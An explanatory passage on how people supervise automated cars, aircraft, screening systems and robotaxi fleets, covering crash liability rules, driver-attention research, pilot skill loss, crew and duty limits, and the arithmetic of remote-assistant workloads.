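Suppose the person in the driver's seat drops a bottle on the approach to the roadworks and looks down to find it. The car drives through the cones and injures a worker. In one version, the car gives no alert and travels 167 metres in the six seconds that the person is looking down. In the other, the car gives a clear alert in good time, but the person keeps searching.

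| Rule | No alert | Timely alert, no response |
|---|---|---|
| The human stays fully liable | The driver is responsible | The driver is responsible |
| Immunity until the transition period ends | The user is immune, and a regulator can act against the company behind the system | The user is responsible for what the car does once the period has ended |
| Presumed defect | The manufacturer is responsible unless it can rebut the presumption | The manufacturer can point to the alert, but would probably also have to show that the car tried to reduce the danger |

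The first rule is the usual starting point for assisted driving. It is simple, and it suits a driver who can reasonably be expected to watch. But it treats a driver who spends six seconds searching for a bottle the same as one who watches television for an hour, and it gives the manufacturer little reason to detect either lapse. It probably doesn't make drivers much more careful either, because those who look away are already risking their own lives. American law does not apply the rule strictly, since the Benavides jury could divide the fault.

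Britain's user-in-charge has immunity only in a car that has passed the test for self-driving. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed that the immunity cover offences that arise from steering, braking and watching the road, such as speeding and dangerous driving. The user would still have to insure the car, keep it roadworthy, secure its load and make sure that children wear seat belts. Users would lose the immunity if they tricked the system, for example by warming a temperature sensor with a hairdryer so the car will drive itself in freezing weather. The Commissions reasoned that users who feared prosecution would feel obliged to keep watching, which would defeat the purpose of the car.

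French law grants a similar immunity only to people who follow the terms of use when they switch on the automation. The Commissions rejected this condition because manufacturers could escape responsibility by writing ever longer terms. A rule against using the system in heavy rain, for instance, would leave the user to decide how heavy the rain was. The Commissions wanted the car to be designed so that it would not drive itself in such weather.

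A user who misses a transition demand may commit an offence if the car then stops in a live motorway lane, even though the manufacturer chose that manoeuvre. This is harsh, but the threat of punishment is most likely to work here, because answering a loud alert is much easier than noticing a silent failure. The rule is fair only if the alert and the time allowed are sufficient.

Some users will be unable to respond because they are ill, and the law of England and Wales handles this badly. A driver with diabetes who loses control after taking insulin without eating can plead automatism, meaning involuntary action, and be acquitted, but one who loses control after failing to take insulin has to plead insanity. The Commissions wanted the government to reform this law for all drivers.

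They also proposed a defence for users who do take over and then commit an offence. They had first suggested excusing only what a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided". Respondents objected that someone who has just looked up cannot drive as well as someone who has been watching. Under the final version, the test is whether the driving fell below the standard reasonably expected in the circumstances, so a court can take account of how slowly awareness returns.

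Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, has proposed that courts presume a defect in the car when ordinary inattention leads to a crash. The injured worker would not have to prove what was wrong with the software, and the manufacturer, which has the car's data, would have to show that the design was adequate. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman suggests asking whether the monitoring system detected that the driver was not paying enough attention, and whether the car responded by driving more cautiously and, if necessary, stopping safely. He would also treat any sudden misbehaviour, such as a violent swerve, as a defect if an ordinary supervisor could not correct it.

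This proposal gives manufacturers the strongest reason to design for real attention, and it fits the evidence that complacency is predictable. Its weakness is that "ordinary" is hard to define. Reaching for a bottle is ordinary, and bending down for a phone arguably is too, but Tesla calls what McGee did reckless. Lawyers would probably argue at length over that distinction. Manufacturers might also protect themselves by issuing so many warnings that drivers start to ignore them, unless courts examined how well the warnings worked.

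### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the person closest to an automated system can be blamed when it fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and its designers, at the expense of the person blamed. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France 447.

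The metaphor partly fits the Tempe crash. Several of Uber's decisions contributed to Herzberg's death, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat. However, Vasquez could easily have looked at the road. The metaphor better describes the test-track drivers who kept their eyes on the road and trusted the car to avoid the obstacle. It explains how the nearest person can end up with the blame, but one still has to ask in each case how much that person could have done.

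Experiments suggest that the public tends to blame the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control of the car, and one could override the other. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but when a human and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Both often make mistakes in assisted-driving crashes, where the car steers towards the hazard and the driver fails to intervene. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that national safety rules might work better.

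Experimental results conflict. Peng Liu and Yong Du, in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), found that people blamed automation more than a human for a comparable part in a crash. Participants in such experiments judge short stories, whose wording can easily change their answers, whereas jurors hear weeks of evidence. The Benavides jury blamed the driver twice as much as Tesla, as Awad and colleagues' results would suggest, but it also awarded large punitive damages against Tesla.

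### Drivers who ignore repeated warnings

Manufacturers reply that a driver who ignores warnings is to blame. After Walter Huang died in the 2018 Mountain View crash, Tesla said that the crash could only have happened because he was not paying attention "despite the car providing multiple warnings". The argument has merit, because warnings alert drivers when they have stopped supervising and give them an easy way to resume. A driver who dismisses repeated warnings to keep playing a game is making a dangerous choice, and the law routinely punishes people for such choices.

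How much blame the driver deserves depends on what the warnings were and when they came. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Huang's hands-on-wheel alerts came more than 15 minutes before his crash. They were evidence of how he had been driving, but they did not warn him about the barrier he hit. Such alerts also do not always mean the driver is inattentive, because the sensor can miss a hand resting on the wheel.

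*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article by researchers in human-automation interaction, argues that manufacturers should share liability for such crashes because they were foreseeable. Under the legal test it cites, designers may be liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between that type of accident and a precaution the designers failed to take. The article points to almost 70 years of research showing that people monitor machines poorly. That research makes inattention foreseeable, but a court would still need evidence that a particular precaution, such as a camera or an automatic stop, would have prevented the crash.

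A driver's fault does not cancel the manufacturer's. If a driver chooses to ignore three warnings and the car records this but continues at full speed, the manufacturer has also made a choice by letting it continue. A court that can divide fault can hold both responsible, and the more warnings the driver ignored, the harder it is for the manufacturer to explain why the car kept going.

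## Displays, shared control, practice and crew rules

A driver can answer every warning promptly and still misunderstand what the car is about to do. Attention checks and the threat of punishment do little to help such a driver. Other measures give supervisors information they lack or keep them doing part of the task. Airlines, airports and nuclear plants also rely on practice, planted tests and rules on how many people must be on duty.

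### Showing what the car has detected and where it will go

A display may reveal a silent failure before it does harm. If the windscreen at the roadworks showed the car's planned path as a green line running through the cones, the driver could see the problem without knowing that the steering assistance relies on painted markings.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this idea on 48 drivers aged 23 to 42, who supervised an assisted car in a simulator. One group saw coloured boxes around the vehicles, pedestrians and signs that the car had detected. Another saw the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

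Every driver faced six silent failures, in which the hazard had no box, the planned path ran into it, or both. Three hazards were in plain view, such as a construction zone, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. After each event, the drivers rated their own awareness and their trust in the car. The table compares each display with no display.

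| Display | Self-rated awareness (highest score 7) | Trust (highest score 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | 0.61 higher | No reliable difference |
| Planned path | No reliable difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both | No reliable difference | 20.8 points higher |

Drivers took over in about 85 per cent of the events, and the displays did not significantly change that share. Wang and colleagues then used a second statistical model to estimate how much of each display's effect on success came through awareness. For the boxes, the effect through awareness was 0.43 on the model's scale, and the remaining effect was 0.01. The researchers concluded that displays help drivers catch silent failures by raising their awareness.

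The same model gives much less support to the planned path. Its benefit through awareness was 0.33, but the rest of its effect was −0.34, so the two cancelled out. The second estimate is very uncertain, and the experiment was small. The researchers calculated that it had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

The link between awareness and success is also doubtful, because drivers filled in the SART-based questionnaire after they knew whether they had caught the failure. SAGAT questions asked before the outcome was clear would have avoided this problem.

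Drivers trusted a car more when the display showed its planned path, even though the car kept failing in front of them. A display that raises trust without helping people take over could encourage the complacency it was meant to prevent. A manufacturer that chose the display its customers trusted most would probably choose the combined version, which produced lower awareness ratings than the boxes alone.

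Light and visibility mattered more than any display. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night and 1.1 seconds later when the hazard was hidden at first. The simulator counted any firm steering or braking as a success, but drivers acted on average 1.1 seconds before they would have collided. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 15 metres in that time and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking, so some of these successes might have been crashes on a real road.

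### Letting the driver steer along

Unlike a display, shared steering gives the driver something to do. Lane-centring systems differ in how they respond when a driver nudges the wheel, for example to give a lorry more room. In IIHS tests described in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, Tesla's and GM's systems stopped steering when the driver did this. A Tesla driver then had to switch the assistance back on, while GM's system could resume by itself once the driver had returned to the centre of the lane. Ford's and Nissan's systems kept helping and let the driver choose the position in the lane.

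Having the system switch off when the driver steers has the advantage that only one party steers at a time. But it also makes every small correction a nuisance, so drivers learn to leave the wheel alone. IIHS's *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol* therefore favours systems that share the steering.

Switching off also creates a mode awareness problem. In the institute's survey of 1,260 owners of the four makes, most owners of each make believed their car shared the steering. A Tesla or GM owner who believes this could nudge the wheel, then relax and expect help that has stopped. If the driver misses the car's signal that the assistance is off, the result is much like a silent failure.

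According to eDriving, a driver-safety company that summarised the survey, owners of cars with shared steering were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations. These answers describe intentions, not actual driving. Knowledge of the design cannot explain the difference, since most owners in every group thought they had shared steering. It may come from the habit of steering along with the system, or from differences between buyers, as cautious drivers may prefer certain makes.

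Sebastiaan Petermeijer, David Abbink and Joost de Winter compared two kinds of steering guidance in a driving simulator in 2015. Their 32 participants always steered, but in some drives the wheel guided their hands continuously towards the centre of the lane, and in others only when they strayed more than half a metre from it. Both kinds of guidance prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre, and drivers preferred it. But when the researchers switched the guidance off without warning, drivers briefly steered worse after continuous guidance and not after the other kind.

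Shared steering can therefore produce some dependence of its own, though these effects passed quickly. It also requires the driver's intended path to roughly match the car's planned path. At the roadworks, a driver moving left to follow the cones might feel the wheel pull back towards the old lane. The pull is useful because the driver can feel where the car is trying to steer, but the driver must be able to overpower it easily.

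### Handing the task back at intervals

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does while the work is under way. One version hands a task back to the person from time to time so that they have to pick up the details again. Another takes over tasks only when the person is overloaded.

Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested the first version in 1996 with the gauge-monitoring task from the earlier complacency experiments. All groups caught few faults during the first 40 minutes with the software. Some participants then watched the gauges without it for ten minutes. After the software resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than before. A return to manual work can thus improve later supervision.

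How often and for how long to hand the task back to the operator is less clear. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, automated a control task for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time and left it to the participants for the rest. They also varied how much the automation did while it was on. Participants monitored a second task throughout.

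The level of automation mattered most for awareness and for performance on the main task. People performed best with a low level and were most aware with an intermediate level, but the extra awareness did not improve their performance. The share of time under automation mostly affected workload and the second task, which people monitored better when the main task was automated for longer. No single setting was therefore best for both tasks.

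These results count against a simple rule such as "manual control for ten minutes in every hour". More manual time left people with less attention for everything else in Kaber and Endsley's experiment, but it refreshed their attention to the task they had neglected in the gauge experiment. A designer has to decide which task the supervisor is most likely to neglect and give that task back to the supervisor.

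What people do during the automated spells also matters. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment with ten levels of automation, people recovered slowly after queuing actions for the computer. Kaber and Endsley suggest in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that queuing drew attention to future tasks and away from the present state of the system.

Each time a car returns control on a schedule, the driver faces the same delays and gaps in awareness as in any other takeover. A car that handed back the steering every half-hour for the driver's benefit would have to do so on a quiet stretch of road, with ample notice, and keep driving if the driver didn't respond. Shared steering avoids this problem because the driver never fully stops steering.

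### Planting false threats

Airport baggage screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a threat, the system reveals that the item was false, removes it and shows the bag again. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to Donald Broadbent, who discussed similar proposals for radar operators and industrial inspectors in 1964.

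The false images address a well-documented weakness. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for either rare or common targets. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not reliably change. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller than the published one.

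Telling people after every search whether they were right made the shift larger, probably because the feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. The airport system also gives immediate feedback, but it does so after a screener reports a threat rather than after every harmless bag, so screeners are less likely to learn from it that threats are rare.

The best data on real screeners come from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million false images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system placed an image in 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers compared each screener's score with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint.

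Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of the covert tests and found the false images more often. Those who were better at spotting false images were also better at spotting real items. For a screener with an average chance of passing a covert test, an image score one standard deviation higher corresponds to a rise in that chance from 79 to roughly 85 per cent. Scores on the false images therefore give some indication of performance on the real task, but they overstate it. According to earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, about a third of such images look unrealistic.

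An airport needs many images to judge one screener fairly. Researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, for a score that has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 took 481. The average screener saw 345 in half a year. Detection rates also rose over the four years, but the data cannot show how much of the rise came from greater skill and how much from recognising the pictures.

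All the screeners saw the images, so none of this shows that the images keep screeners alert. Evidence on that question comes from laboratories. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common, with feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

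Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested planted targets in a simplified breast screening task. In the standard procedure, two people examined every image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person examined each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. In the more realistic of the two experiments, people using the alternative procedure found more targets but raised more false alarms, and their ability to distinguish images with a target from those without hardly changed. They also took longer. In the first experiment, clearing an image took 22.8 seconds on average with planted targets and 13.5 without.

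Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. They tested mainly seven pairs of young volunteers, so they could have missed a small benefit, but their result agrees with the meta-analysis. Planted targets mainly make people more ready to say "yes". Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of a false alarm, which means opening a bag at an airport but may mean a frightened patient and an unnecessary biopsy in breast screening.

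Planted events suit baggage screening because a false image of a gun endangers nobody, the system can remove it at once, and the bag can wait. None of this is true in a moving car. If a manufacturer deliberately made the steering assistance fail to test whether drivers noticed, those who didn't would leave the lane. A false pedestrian on the windscreen could make a driver brake hard in front of a lorry.

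It would be safer to run drills on an empty stretch of motorway, where a car with conditional automation could issue a practice transition demand and keep driving if the driver did not respond. Drivers would learn the sound of the alert and how to take over, and the manufacturer would learn how long they need. After too many drills, however, drivers would learn that the alert seldom matters. Drills with an alert also give no practice at noticing silent failures, a skill that pilots and nuclear operators develop in simulators.

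### Air France 447 and the skills that fade

In June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was level and under control, and the crew needed only to hold a suitable attitude and engine power until the readings returned about a minute later. Instead the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

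A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned a stall. Later the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data and the warning stopped. When one co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning came back, which made the correct action seem wrong.

The French accident investigation bureau's final report on the crash, published in 2012, found that the co-pilots had never trained in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Writers often cite the crash as proof that automation erodes flying skill, but the co-pilots could hardly have lost skills they had never acquired. Automation contributed because it normally did this part of the flying, which left pilots and their trainers little reason to practise it.

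In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment on which skills pilots retain. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand flying and instrument scanning remained mostly sound, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had far more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

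Bainbridge had predicted that both manual and cognitive skills would fade, and Casner's results suggest that they fade at different rates. Pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation flew seemed to keep more of their cognitive skills, which suggests a remedy. But Casner's study had only 16 pilots, and a larger one, published by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann in 2016, found losses in hand flying as well. In that study, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

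Aviation authorities have responded mostly with advice. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that continuous use of automatic systems does not reinforce manual flying skills, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued similar advice that year. In 2016 a US government audit criticised the FAA for having no adequate way to check whether airlines' pilots kept up these skills. The FAA published a fuller circular in 2022, which was also advisory.

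Practice during ordinary flights cannot cover the situation that the Air France crew faced. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, aircraft may be separated vertically by only 1,000 feet, so the rules generally require automatic altitude control in level flight. In 2013 the FAA therefore suggested flying by hand outside this airspace. Pilots can practise high-altitude handling only in a simulator that reproduces a stall realistically. Since 2019, American rules have required airlines to train pilots in full stalls.

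Drivers have no equivalent of this system. They pass one test, usually when young, and nobody checks them in a simulator every six or twelve months. People whose cars drive themselves on motorways will still steer through towns, which probably maintains their manual skills. Casner's results suggest that their ability to judge traffic at motorway speed would decline first.

### Whether doctors lose skill after working with AI

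The clearest claim that AI erodes an expert skill comes from research on colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI software that draws a box around suspicious tissue on the doctor's screen. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

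The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They focused mainly on examinations done without the software, to see how the doctors managed on their own.

| Examinations | Patients | Patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
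| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall is real and the patients were comparable, then in about one patient in 17, doctors failed to find an adenoma when they would have found one before. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The main objection is that other things changed besides the software. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, an increase of 74 per cent, and busier doctors may inspect less carefully with or without AI. The researchers also did not choose at random which patients were examined with the software, so the patients examined without it afterwards may have differed from the earlier ones in ways other than age and sex.

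The third row of the table adds to these doubts. Even with the software running, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before they had the software. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if workload or a change in patients had lowered detection both with and without the software. Lost skill alone would not explain it, unless the doctors had also stopped looking properly when the software's boxes were there to help.

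Three months is also a short time for doctors with such long experience to lose a skill. They may instead have formed a habit of waiting for the software's box, which could disappear as quickly as it formed. The study did not record eye movements or any other data that would distinguish a lost skill from a habit. A convincing test would assign doctors at random to periods with and without the software, keep their workload constant and follow them for longer.

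The possibility also matters for cars, because the boxes in Wang and colleagues' simulator work in a similar way. Drivers in the simulator had to notice that a box was missing. A driver who had spent a year looking for boxes might look less at anything without one, and a single-drive experiment could not detect this.

### How many people must be on duty, and for how long

Adding a second supervisor is an old safeguard against the failings of the first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required a plant with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission also required an engineer on each shift to advise the operators during abnormal events. The engineer gave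 the crew a different kind of knowledge as well as another observer.

Adding a second person to check for faults helps less than one might expect, because people tend to miss the same things. If two people each miss 20 per cent of faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent of faults will get past both. If the second person catches only half of what the first overlooks, 10 per cent will. Chen and Howe cite evidence from Wolfe's experiments that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other usually does too.

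Automation does not seem to weaken this tendency. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight. Crews were just as likely to miss events the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Air France 447 had two co-pilots in their seats when the trouble began, and neither identified the stall.

Limits on working time deal with a different weakness, and they vary enormously.

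| Supervisor | Limit |
|---|---|
| Baggage screeners in the EU | 20 minutes at the X-ray screen at a time |
| British air traffic controllers | Two hours on duty before a break of at least 30 minutes |
| American nuclear operators, under a rule of 2008 | 16 hours' work in any 24, and 72 in any seven days |
| Ships' watchkeepers, under international rules | At least ten hours' rest in any 24, with some exceptions |

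The first two limits are meant to keep attention from declining during continuous watching, and the last two to prevent exhaustion. A nuclear operator could comply with the hours rule and still watch an uneventful display for far longer than half an hour, the point after which Mackworth's participants began to miss signals. Nuclear operators have other duties that break up the watching, but the hours rule doesn't ensure this.

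There is little evidence for the 20-minute limit. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over time, and that many airports would find longer spells practical. Rotation is easy at a checkpoint, where screeners can move to searching bags by hand, but someone alone in a car has nobody to rotate with.

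### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Airlines and manufacturers have an interest in reducing crews, and cruise is the obvious phase to start with because the autopilot does nearly all the flying. On long flights today, an extra pilot lets crew members rest in turn while two stay at the controls. Under "extended minimum crew operations", one pilot would fly alone in cruise while the other rested, and both would be present for take-off and landing.

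EASA commissioned research on this idea and on flights with a single pilot throughout. EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations* requires both to be at least as safe as current flights with more than one pilot. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the risks for the agency in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025), the project concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpit designs. More research and new technology would be needed first.

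AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists fatigue, drowsiness, sudden pilot illness and the loss of cross-checking (each pilot verifying what the other does) among the risks that current cockpits could not sufficiently reduce. The conclusion applied even to flights with only one pilot in cruise. Skitka and Mosier's results suggest that cross-checking catches fewer of the automation's errors than supporters of the practice assume. The case for two pilots is much stronger when one of them falls ill or asleep, since the other can take over at once.

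A resting colleague is a poor substitute for a second pilot on duty. The captain of Air France 447 was on his rest break when the autopilot disconnected, and he returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later. He then had less than three minutes to understand a situation that had confused the two pilots who saw it develop. A pilot woken from deep sleep would also need time to become fully alert. A pilot on the ground could in principle provide the second check, but remote crews have their own difficulties.

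EASA's finding means that nobody has yet shown one pilot in cruise to be as safe as two, not that one pilot has been proven less safe. The agency placed the burden of proof on those who want the change. That burden is hard to meet, because accidents in cruise are so rare that years of trial flights without one would reveal little. Supporters will have to rely on simulator studies in which tired pilots face failures alone, and on cockpits that can detect an incapacitated pilot and keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot is ready to fly.

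## Supervising from a distance and supervising several machines

A robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat to take over. When it meets something it cannot handle, it calls a person in a control room, who may be in another country and may be responsible for dozens of other cars. Companies supervise some drones and a few ships in a similar way. Remote supervisors lack information that people on board pick up without trying, and a supervisor with several machines leaves most of them unwatched at any moment.

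### What a remote supervisor loses

A remote supervisor has only what the cameras cover and the network delivers, while a driver can feel the car brake, hear a siren and turn to look behind. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of ways to guide automated cars past roadworks, lists the lack of physical sensation, the lack of sound, and delay among the important human factors in remote operation. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission noted that people find it hard to judge distance on a flat screen, and that screens can weaken their sense of urgency and their empathy. Extra displays can replace some of the lost information, but they may overload someone supervising several vehicles.

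The picture takes time to reach the control room, and a command takes time to travel back. If the two delays add up to 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 4 metres after an event before the remote driver's command can reach it, not counting the driver's reaction time. People can partly adapt to a constant delay by steering early. A varying delay can be harder to cope with than a long one, so the Commissions' report treats consistent transmission as a possible basic requirement.

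A remote supervisor may also know nothing about the journey so far. Someone reading email in a car with conditional automation has to go through all the stages of a takeover, but probably knows that it is raining and that the car is on a motorway. A remote operator may never have seen the street the call comes from. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) draws on interviews with experts to describe the usual sequence, in which the operator waits, receives a notification, and only then begins to assess the situation.

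### Driving, monitoring and assisting

People operate or supervise vehicles remotely in three ways, which need very different amounts of situational awareness. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from the control room. In continuous remote monitoring, the vehicle drives itself while a person watches, ready to intervene. In remote assistance, the vehicle drives itself and a person responds when it sends a request for help, for example by confirming that the object in its lane is an empty bag.

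*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance by how the vehicle uses the person's input. The person is driving if the input goes straight to the steering, the brakes or the software that controls them, and assisting if the vehicle uses it only to interpret the scene or plan its path. The distinction does not depend on the equipment in the control room. An assistant could turn a steering wheel to show which way round an obstacle the car should go, while the car checks the route and drives it.

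| Work | Who drives | When the person must watch | What a lost connection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | The person | Throughout | The car has lost its driver and must stop itself |
| Continuous monitoring | The car | Throughout | The car has lost a safeguard it depends on |
| Assistance on request | The car | During the call, and for as long as the advice takes the car beyond its limits | The car must wait or find another way |

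The last entry under "must watch" applies at the roadworks. Suppose a driverless car stops at the cones because its software classifies the temporary lane as blocked, and an assistant tells it that the lane is clear. The car may now ignore an object it had detected, so its own collision avoidance is no longer reliable. Shi and colleagues therefore consider continuous monitoring mandatory until the car is back within the conditions it was designed for. If the assistant approves the path and moves on to the next call, the car has no competent observer.

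The Law Commissions initially thought a car could count as self-driving if someone in a control room monitored it. They changed their minds after a significant minority of respondents found it odd that watching from a desk should be acceptable when watching from the driving seat was not. Under the test they recommended, a car is not self-driving if it needs a person watching a screen to prevent a crash. This is consistent with the research on vigilance, since nothing suggests that people watch better from a desk than from a car.

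Assistance can also cause harm, even though the assistant never touches the controls. The Commissions gave the example of an assistant who declares a bag harmless when it contains concrete. In January 2024 a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco reportedly ran a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction, and a moped rider who had entered the junction fell. The Department for Transport holds that assistance should not be safety critical and that the car should keep final responsibility for how it drives. That is realistic when the car can check the advice, such as a suggested path through open road, but much less so when the car requested help because it could not identify what its sensors detected.

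### How many machines one person can look after

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out in 2003. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. The number of machines one person can handle is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

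If a robotaxi drives for 57 minutes between calls and each call takes 3 minutes, the fan-out is 57/3 + 1 = 20. While the person helps one car, the other 19 drive themselves. If the person needs an extra minute to understand each scene, each call takes 4 minutes and the fan-out falls to about 15.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the machines are identical, that each one needs attention just as the operator finishes with the last, and that the operator works without a pause. It also omits the time taken to switch between scenes, unless that time is included in the interaction time. In 2008 M. L. Cummings and P. J. Mitchell added the time that machines spend waiting because the operator is busy with another machine, needs to reorient, or has not noticed a problem. In their simulation of several unmanned aircraft, these waits reduced the predicted number per operator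 by up to 67 per cent, and lost situational awareness caused most of the waiting. Even with highly automated aircraft that needed the operator only for exceptions, lost awareness reduced the number by 36 per cent.

Real and proposed ratios of vehicles to supervisors differ enormously. In the Japanese town of Eiheiji, one person has overseen three slow electric carts on a fixed route. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, said in November 2023 that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo reportedly told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. In 2020 Robert Hampshire and colleagues calculated that, with a national network, one remote operator could replace 14,840 drivers. These ratios alone are a poor measure of safety, because an assistant whose cars request help once a month has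 less to do than one whose three carts request it every ten minutes.

Cruise also said that its cars received help 2 to 4 per cent of the time, so an assistant with 15 to 20 cars would have been busy for 30 to 80 per cent of a shift. By the fan-out formula, the same assistant could have managed 25 to 50 cars. Cruise had good reason to assign fewer, because several cars can need help at once.

### Why calls pile up

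Suppose one assistant receives an average of ten calls an hour at random moments and answers them in order. Calls last 3 minutes on average, but many are shorter and a few are much longer. The assistant is busy for half the hour, which looks comfortable. The standard result for such a queue is

average wait = average call length × busy share / (1 − busy share).

With 3-minute calls, the average wait is 3 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 3 minutes. If the assistant needs one more minute per call to grasp an unfamiliar scene, they are busy for two-thirds of the hour, and the average wait rises to 4 × 0.667 / 0.333 = 8 minutes. Making calls a third longer therefore makes cars wait more than two and a half times as long.

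| Average call | Assistant busy | Average wait before an answer | Cars that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 3 minutes | 9% |
| 4 minutes | 67% | 8 minutes | 29% |
| 5 minutes | 83% | 25 minutes | 60% |

At 6 minutes per call, the assistant has no free time and the backlog keeps growing. If every call took the same amount of time, the waits in the table would be half as long, but calls for help probably vary in length.

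Cars wait much less when several assistants share calls. Two assistants who share 20 calls an hour, at 4 minutes each, keep cars waiting for 3.2 minutes on average instead of 8. Ten who share 100 calls keep them waiting for about 13 seconds, although each assistant is just as busy as before. Cruise's claim that it answered 98 per cent of calls within three seconds is therefore plausible for a large control room. However, assistants who share calls see each car less often. A person who always looks after the same ten cars may remember the roadworks from the last call, while a person in a large pool probably starts each call without such knowledge.

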